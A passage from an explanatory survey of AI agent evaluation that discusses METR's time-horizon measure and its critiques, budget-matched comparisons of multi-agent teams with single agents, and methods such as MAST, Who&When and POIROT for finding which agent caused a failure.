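METR therefore already relies on estimated human times. It had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. By its own analysis, 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Some tasks are probably at the top of the scale only because someone overestimated how long they take, which makes the strongest agents look better than they are. A rough correction lowered the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR considers the size of this effect very uncertain.

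*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human times from the results of AI models. It first estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line accounts for 81 percent of the variation, and each unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The line can then be used to estimate human times for tasks where they haven't been measured exactly, including those in SWE-bench Verified. Because these estimates are based on difficulty for AI, a task that is quick for people but hard for AI gets a long human time. A horizon based on them therefore can't show where difficulty for AI differs from difficulty for people.

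METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

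The models did worse on work that requires judgment. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the move to more creative tests but said that much more work is needed. "Useful" is a demanding standard, and the result on evaluation design would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same reviewers would find useful.

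### How firm the trend is

Many people use METR's chart to judge how fast AI is improving, and for that purpose the horizon's doubling time matters more than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who attempted a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six, so leaving out such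 attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR's overestimates of the length of long tasks have the opposite effect, and nobody has established which bias is larger. ErnestScribbler also notes that the scale would be compressed at the top if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the trend.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more than the human times do. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024, even though the two suites largely overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks in common and warns against treating their results as independent replications. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent in the move, while those of two versions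 of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical objection that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because each additional task a new model solves multiplies its horizon by a similar amount. The curve does determine how solved tasks convert to hours, but not how many more tasks each new model solves or how soon the model appears, and the fit doesn't use release dates. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, though its rate depends on how METR's tasks are spread along the scale.

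### Where ten times longer is hardly harder

Hours also don't mean the same thing at every point on METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with one flexible curve for all the models and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results.

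Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose in a nearly straight line outside that range. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

On all 12 measures they used, their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. It also gives reason for caution about the longer tasks METR is adding, because the line might bend again beyond 30 hours.

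Nguyen and Fithian also found that an agent's runs at the same task agree more often than METR's curve implies. All runs had the same result for 83 percent of model-task pairs, while the straight-line model predicted about 60 percent. Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so new tasks would narrow the interval more than extra runs of the same tasks would, as with GPQA-Diamond.

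They also calculated each model's general ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its hours are misleading.

### Tidy tasks and hired experts

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin says he thinks the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. In METR's tasks, a program scores the result, no other agents are involved, a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. METR listed these differences from real work and rated its tasks for "messiness". Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

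METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. The hours measure how long a task would take a new employee or a freelancer, who has to learn what an experienced colleague already knows. These caveats address exaggerated readings of the chart, but they don't settle how much of the progress carries over to messy work.

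OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on real research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore improved quickly at real work, but from a lower level than METR's chart might suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with horizons of several hours, which he extrapolated from a general capability index. Part of the gap comes from that extrapolation, and part from the fact that METR times people who are new to the code, while the company figures are based on specialists who know their own code.

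Witkin also criticizes the sample of people. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original study used only 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks that make up most of its range, or about three per task. He adds that METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR replies that they are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that it asks them to work as quickly as possible.

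The pay scheme gave people less reason to work slowly than Witkin suggests, because it included bonuses, which he also describes. Suppose the rate is $60 an hour and people take four hours on average. Someone who finishes first, in three hours, earns $180 in wages, $120 for succeeding and $240 for being fastest, or $540 in total. Someone who succeeds after six hours earns $480. Only a person with no hope of being fastest gains by slowing down. The small sample is a more serious problem, especially for long tasks, but it mostly affects the level of the horizons, not their growth.

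### Scales without a longest task

METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which people and AI agents would improve the same thing by the same amount. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. A better agent can find further gains until the contest runs out of possible improvements. The cost of human progress is very uncertain, and the result covers only one contest so far.

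The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it isn't limited by the longest task in a single test. Like METR's curve, it builds on item response theory, but it doesn't tie difficulty to human time. Models that have taken more than one benchmark provide the link between them. Suppose models A and B have both taken an old test, and B and C a newer, harder one. A and C have no test in common, but B's results show how much harder the new test is, so A and C can be compared. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one without timing anybody and keep using the old results.

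A point on the index, however, has no meaning outside it. A reader can picture a four-hour task but not a gain of five points. Naam notes that among the models METR has tested, five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. This relationship gives the points a rough meaning within the range of METR's suite, but using it to assign horizons to stronger models assumes that it continues where METR has no reliable measurements.

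A benchmark index is better suited than a time horizon to measuring how fast models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) relied on an index instead of time horizons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can't check most of the assessment's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

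Combining more benchmarks doesn't help measure ability at work that none of them covers. METR cautioned that Anthropic's index contains easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models directly on such tasks because a program can check the answers. An index built mostly from them may therefore rise faster than models' ability at the work METR's staff had to judge themselves.

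## Google's study of agent teams: comparing a team with a single agent

A team of AI agents often scores higher than one agent, but the score doesn't show why. The team may coordinate well, or it may have better instructions, extra tools, a stronger model among its members, or a larger token budget. Five agents that talk for three rounds make about 15 model calls, and many published studies compare such a team with a single agent that makes one call.

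Comparing a debating team only with a single agent can wrongly credit the discussion for the team's higher accuracy. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five agents answered questions and then debated. Across 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average. A majority vote over the five agents' initial answers was right 74.7 percent of the time, but after the debate accuracy fell to 71.5 percent. The whole gain over a single agent came from having five answers, and the debate lost some of it.

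### Four ways to organise a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT compared single agents with four forms of team.

- **Independent:** three agents each work on the task alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, reviews what they return and can send them back to work, for up to five rounds.
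- **Decentralized:** three agents exchange and criticise answers for three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to one another.

The third version of the preprint covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a form of organisation and a benchmark. The nine main models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine are now more than a year old. The table gives average success rates in percent.

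| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 35 | 63, centralized | 55, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web pages) | 32 | 35, decentralized | 21, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email) | 63 | 66, decentralized | 56, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52 | 51, hybrid | 44, independent |
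| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35, independent | 28, centralized |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57 | 35, hybrid | 17, independent |

Relative to a single agent, the teams' results range from a gain of 81 percent on Finance Agent to a loss of 70 percent on PlanCraft, averaging a loss of 0.3 percent over all benchmarks and team forms. The small differences on the two programming benchmarks mean little because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each. One task changes a model's score by 5 points, and the 95 percent interval for a single configuration typically extends about 20 points to each side.

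### Work that splits and work that doesn't

The traces may explain why the results on Finance Agent and PlanCraft differed so much. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. They can work at the same time, and each can go deeper into its part than a single agent that does everything in turn.

Making a diorite wall in PlanCraft takes three actions: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the grid, and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so the third agent could have finished the task alone. Instead, the team spent much of its effort on messages.

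Handovers are most harmful when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a task has five such steps and a single agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. The task succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. If five agents do one step each, they also need four handovers. If each handover loses something essential 2 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 71 percent.

A checking agent can raise the rate again. Suppose one agent does all five steps and a checker reviews each of them. The checker catches 80 percent of mistakes, never rejects good work, and sends each mistake it catches back for one more try. Each step then succeeds with probability

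0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and all five succeed 94 percent of the time. The cost is five checks and an average of 0.2 repeated steps, or 10.2 model calls instead of 5. If the checker also rejects one good step in ten, the success rate drops to 92 percent and the cost rises to 10.7 calls.

A single agent could use ten calls to do the whole task twice. At least one of two independent attempts succeeds 95 percent of the time, which is as good as using the checker. This only helps if there is a way to identify which attempt worked, such as a software test. Otherwise, the money is better spent on the checker.

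A real checker may catch far less. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, built a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all based on the same small model. They gave the team and a single agent the same number of model calls for improving their instructions, then tested both on 134 simulated household tasks. The team solved 76.9 percent and the single agent 75.4 percent, a difference of two tasks, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The critic stepped in 163 times and never changed the executor's decision. A stronger model might make a more useful critic.

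### Did the teams have a larger budget?

Kim and colleagues gave every form the same task instructions and tools. They also say they matched the computing budget, but they give conflicting accounts of how. In one place they describe equal limits on the total number of iterations (steps in which an agent acts and sees the result), and in another an equal number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial.

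The settings in the paper's appendix don't fit either description. A single agent had at most 10 iterations. A decentralized team had three agents, each with three rounds of three iterations, for a total of 27 iterations, and the agents in a centralized team could have 45. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26.1 for decentralized teams, 27.7 for centralized teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams.

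Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate (46.6 and 46.3 percent), but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that a comparison can show a team's advantage only if the single agent had at least as large a budget as the team. A single agent that does as well with no more than the team's budget is enough to show that the team has no advantage. The PlanCraft result stands under this rule because the teams did worse even with more turns. The Finance Agent result is less certain, since a single agent with 28 turns might have closed part of the gap.

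Communication overhead also grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs that may need to exchange messages, and nine form 36. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the traces to estimate how much each type of team amplifies errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. Their explanation is that an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it combines the results, while an independent team passes every mistake into the answer.

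The factor of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and doesn't mean 17 times as many failures. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents 53 percent, a ratio of only 1.2. Kim and colleagues report a coordination failure rate of zero for independent teams, because their members never communicate, so it's hard to see what the estimate measures for them. The factor didn't significantly predict success once the paper's statistical model included the other measures.

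The study's breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret. Agents failed to use an established fact at a rate of 24.1 percent in independent teams and 8.3 percent in centralized ones, which fits the idea that an orchestrator keeps track of what the team knows. Coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones, which have the most complicated rules.

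Agents in a discussion can also persuade one another to accept an error. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small Llama model debate multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. All five ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent when five copies answered separately.

### Choosing the form in advance

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts success from measures such as the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and the amount of communication. It picked the best form for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for random choice. These configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest, so the 87 percent is little evidence of how well the statistical model would choose for a new kind of work, although *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu,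 2026), Google's summary of an earlier version of the paper, describes the figure as applying to "unseen tasks".

The statistical model predicted that the hybrid form would be best for three new AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but a different form was best each time. It also predicted success rates with only modest accuracy, with an R² of 0.37 on held-out data. A much simpler version that used only general ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.36, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing to the accuracy.

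The study's best-known rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their stricter test supports a different result, that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. Diminishing returns would appear as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, but that interaction is not significant in the stricter test (p = 0.105).

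The rule also held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the programming tests. In all nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45 percent, at least one of the four kinds of team beat it. This is weak evidence, because if the single agent and the four kinds of team were equally good, a team would come first 80 percent of the time. The rule has better support where the single agent scored 45 percent or more, since it beat all four kinds of team in six of those seven cases. Workbench is an exception, because decentralized teams did slightly better there even though single agents solved 63 percent of the tasks.

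### Giving one agent the team's budget

Several studies from 2026 control the budget more strictly. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. Answering the questions required using several facts in sequence. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across four models and two benchmarks.

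| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 |

At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team produces much useful reasoning. With more tokens, the single agent leads slightly, even though the comparison favours teams by picking the best of five kinds at each budget. The token limit also favours teams because it doesn't count the instructions and messages that agents read, and teams read more of these. Teams sometimes did better, though. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate beat the standard single agent by 3 points on the harder benchmark at 10,000 tokens.

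Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem from information theory. If C is everything the single agent can read and M is the messages that a team writes from C, then

I(answer; C) ≥ I(answer; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than its source, so an ideal reader of the whole source would do at least as well. Real models are not ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the context with random text, the single agent still led, but at 70 percent a team that worked through the question in stages did clearly better. The theorem also doesn't cover a team whose members go out and find new evidence.

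A fair budget can be surprisingly large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers cost as many tokens as a debate between K agents over T rounds:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first part counts the agents' own answers. The second counts the messages they read from one another after the opening round. Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. For five agents, three rounds and an r of 0.2, the total is 15 + 8 = 23, so the debate should be compared with a vote over 23 separate answers, not five. In the experiment with the small Llama model, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above.

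Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared 516 team configurations from nine studies with the available single-agent results. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes or single agents with a matched budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a vote, but in 53 of these they did not beat the vote. These results don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams. The audit also isn't fully independent evidence, because one of the nine studies is Google's.

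*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on MMLU-Pro. With similar amounts of compute, debate beat repeated sampling by 1.3 points, and a "mixture of agents", in which models read and combine earlier models' answers, beat repeated sampling by 2.7 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the methods used comparable but not exactly equal compute, which matters for gains this small.

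Teams have a more convincing advantage on work that divides into parts a program can check. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write software and a proof that it is correct, and the team splits the proof into smaller goals. Giving a team more model calls was better than starting a second copy until about 1,200 calls, compared with about 22 for an agent working in sequence.

The equal-budget results agree with Google's on sequential work, where teams use more computation but are seldom more accurate. They don't refute the teams' large gain on Finance Agent, because they come mostly from questions that don't require research with tools. To test that gain, someone would have to rerun Finance Agent with a single agent that has as many tokens and searches as the team.

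### What a gap between two scores can show

In Google's study, Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, both as single agents and in teams. The benchmark has 100 tasks, so each percentage point in the table is one task.

| Model | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
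| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of a difference here is about 5 points, so a lead of less than about 10 points isn't significant. GPT-5.2's best teams lead by only 3 points, and they are the best of four forms, so the teams had extra chances to score well by luck. If all four forms had a true success rate of 45 percent and independent errors, the best would score about 50 percent on average. The errors aren't fully independent, because all the forms attempted the same tasks, but picking the best form still favours the teams. The table gives no good evidence that a team improves GPT-5.2.

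Both Gemini models gained 14 points, which is significant even after allowing for four comparisons, so Google's best team setup probably beats its single-agent setup on these tasks. But coordination may not be the reason. Extra searching could also help a single agent with web research, and AISI's tests showed that single agents' scores on several benchmarks keep rising with larger token budgets. The independent teams don't settle this, because they joined their answers without voting. A better test would compare the best team with a vote among single agents that together used as many tokens.

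### Repeated runs and full costs

Team scores probably vary more from run to run than those of single agents, for which Bjarnason and colleagues found ranges of up to 6 points. A team makes more model calls, and each one can change the rest of the run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that agents' results vary most on complex tasks, because early differences compound. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) adds that methods that make more calls have more chances to run into a problem in the environment, such as a web page that doesn't load. In a centralized team, a poor plan also affects every worker. Voting reduces variation, since independent mistakes partly cancel. Direct measurements of how much more teams vary are still missing.

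*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how this noise can mislead. Its team of agents ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers reran the system on 624 patients, each time without one of the agents that work after the diagnosis. Those agents can't affect the ranking, but the score still moved by up to 2.4 points because the diagnosing agent's answers varied between runs. A developer who compared single runs might have concluded that removing the agent that writes the explanations improves the diagnoses.

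Suppose a single agent has a within-question variance of 0.06 and a team has 0.12. If each runs once on each of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their average scores on those tasks is 4.2 points. If each runs five times per task, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. The team needs twice as many runs as the single agent for an equally precise score, and each team run usually costs more.

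A sound comparison reports the number of runs, a confidence interval, and the total tokens and cost of both systems, including the messages agents reread. It should also give the number of separate attempts and of calls to tools or checking programs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a comparison in which the team scored 96.5 percent and the single agent 57.0, but the team had better tools, so the gap is weak evidence about teamwork. Developers who tried many team designs should report that too. In a simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, picking the best one without accounting for the search produced a false win 24.6 percent of the time.

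Elapsed time should be reported separately from token use. If three searches take 4, 5 and 9 minutes and combining the results takes 2, a team that searches in parallel finishes in 11 minutes, while a single agent needs 18 for the searches alone. But waiting for other agents can make a team slow. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the team tasks took longest, although the single-agent tasks used nearly twice as many tokens on average. This shows that tokens are a poor guide to time, but not that teams are slower, because the two groups had different tasks.

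Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, notes that most benchmarks used for teams were built for single agents. Their scores don't show duplicated work or whether a team can recover when one member gets stuck. Evaluators have to check the traces for both, and to find which agent caused a failure.

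## MAST and Who&When: finding which agent caused a failure

Suppose three agents, a planner, a coder and a reviewer, work together on a program, and the program crashes. The benchmark records only that the run failed. The planner may have left out a requirement, the coder may have misread one, or the reviewer may have approved the code without running it. A success rate over hundreds of runs doesn't show which agent is at fault either, since a team that solves 60 percent of its tasks may have one weak agent or three mediocre ones.

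Developers need to know more because each explanation calls for a different repair. Rewriting the coder's instructions won't help if the planner never passed on the requirement. The same question matters for liability when the agents belong to different companies and a customer has lost money. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. Logs preserve the evidence, but someone still has to work out who caused the harm.

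### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) created the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from traces of seven popular systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. Experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and grouped the problems without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, reached a kappa of 0.88. Newcomers might agree less, because these annotators had helped to shape the definitions.

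An AI judge based on OpenAI's o1 then labelled more than 1,600 traces. It matched the experts on 94 percent of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The agreement rate is higher than kappa partly because most of the 14 types are absent from any given trace, so "no" is usually the right label. The table gives each type's percentage of all failures found.

| Category | Total | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 | Repeating steps 15.7; not knowing when to stop 12.4; disobeying the task 11.8; losing earlier conversation 2.8; disobeying the assigned role 1.5 |
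| Misalignment between agents | 32.4 | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2; drifting off the task 7.4; not asking for clarification 6.8; restarting the conversation 2.2; ignoring another agent 1.9; withholding information 0.9 |
| Verification | 23.5 | Wrong checks 9.1; missing or incomplete checks 8.2; stopping too early 6.2 |

System design and misalignment between agents together account for about three quarters of the failures, but this is limited evidence against teamwork because some of these failures can happen with a single agent. The largest type of "misalignment between agents" is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own action. Without it, the category falls to about 19 percent of all failures. A single agent can also repeat steps or fail to notice when it should stop, and a stronger model might do so less often in the same design.

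The categories are still useful for repair. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later worked with IBM Research, using MAST to turn traces from ITBench into a profile of failure types. ITBench tests agents on tasks such as investigating computer outages and typically reports only a success rate. A developer who sees many missing checks in the profile knows to add a test, whichever agent made the original mistake. But the profile doesn't identify the agent or step that caused a particular failure.

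### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had AI judges read the log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step of the decisive error. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams.

An error by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run with that error corrected, the condition is

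Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the answer.

An algorithm designed most of the teams, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with agents for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. They didn't rerun the teams with the errors corrected, so the labels are informed opinions about what a correction would have done.

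Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-4o. One gave the model the whole log at once, another showed it one step at a time until it found an error, and the third repeatedly asked which half of the log contained the error. Giving it the whole log worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. Showing it one step at a time worked best for identifying the step with the error, but the answer was right only 14.2 percent of the time. On the longest logs, GPT-4o identified almost no steps correctly with any of the three methods.

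The errors partly cancelled when verdicts were counted over many runs, and all three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A developer could use these counts to decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual verdicts were wrong. A customer seeking compensation for one failure would need the verdict on that failure to be right.

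### Better models and organised logs

Several later methods organise the log before they look for the error. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduces a hierarchical method called ECHO. When ECHO examines a step, it keeps the neighbouring steps in full, the key reasoning from steps two or three away, short summaries of steps four to six away, and only milestones from the rest. Three AI analysts with different instructions then vote, and confident answers get more weight. ECHO used about three times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

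In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use one agent to turn the log into a graph. Each link shows where an agent reused earlier work in a way connected with the failure. A second agent follows the links backwards and moves the blame to an earlier agent only if the original log confirms that the later agent's output contains the error the link describes. The paper also reports figures for CHIEF, a method that arranges the log as a hierarchy of causes.

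The table compares accuracy, in percent, when the judge doesn't know the right answer to the team's task.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
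| ECHO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 27.2 | 67.9 | 26.8 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Much of the progress came from stronger models. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 raised step accuracy on the generated teams by 33 points. The graph added another 9 points, or 11 of the 125 logs, which is about two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. The graph's lead over the previous best result of 51.6 percent could easily be due to chance. On Magentic-One, the best methods identified the right step in 17 of 58 logs. Who&When has been public since 2025, so its labels may be in newer models' training data.

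CHIEF's result may depend on the model. When Bakish and colleagues ran its published code with Opus 5, it reached only 51.7 percent agent accuracy and 19.0 percent step accuracy on Magentic-One.

### Asking the agents themselves

POIROT has the team's own agents find which of them caused the failure. Each agent reviews its own part in the run, notes anything suspicious about the others, and votes privately. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on 121 of the generated teams in Who&When and measured only whether it named the right agent. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the votes were right in 55.4 percent of cases, compared with 30.6 percent for a single evaluator using the same model. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Each case had one responsible agent, and POIROT always named exactly one, while the single evaluator's answer was counted wrong if it named an extra agent or none.

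In another test, the researchers planted faults in a team of 12 agents that analyse shares. The agents identified the faulty agent in 85 percent of sessions when they voted independently, but in only 36 percent when they read one another's reviews before voting. The sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from after the simulated date, and most of the reviews mentioned it. Many agents still voted for the faulty agent but also voted for the analyst that had used the feed, which then received at least as many votes as the faulty agent. As with the debating teams in the previous section, discussion made the agents' errors more alike.

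Independent review uses many tokens because every agent has to read its log twice. On the share-trading team, it used 14 to 23 times as many tokens as a single evaluator.

### Why one rerun can't settle the cause

An evaluator who calls an error decisive is making a claim about a run that never happened, one in which the error was corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for evaluators to carry out that run. They can restore the team's state just before the suspected error, correct the error, and let the agents continue. But the later steps will vary by chance even without a correction.

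The definition in Who&When sidesteps this problem by having later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means the team makes no further mistakes, almost any early error is decisive. A more practical measure is the effect on the chance of success:

effect = Pr(success if corrected) − Pr(success if left unchanged)

Evaluators would estimate the team's success rates with and without the correction by replaying the run many times from the same point. One successful replay with the correction is weak evidence that it helped, since the team might have succeeded anyway. Suppose the team succeeds in 70 percent of replays with the correction and 30 percent without it. With 20 replays of each kind, the 95 percent interval for the 40-point effect runs from about 12 to 68 points; with 100 of each, it runs from about 27 to 53. Testing every step of a 50-step log with 20 replays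 of each kind takes 2,000 replays.

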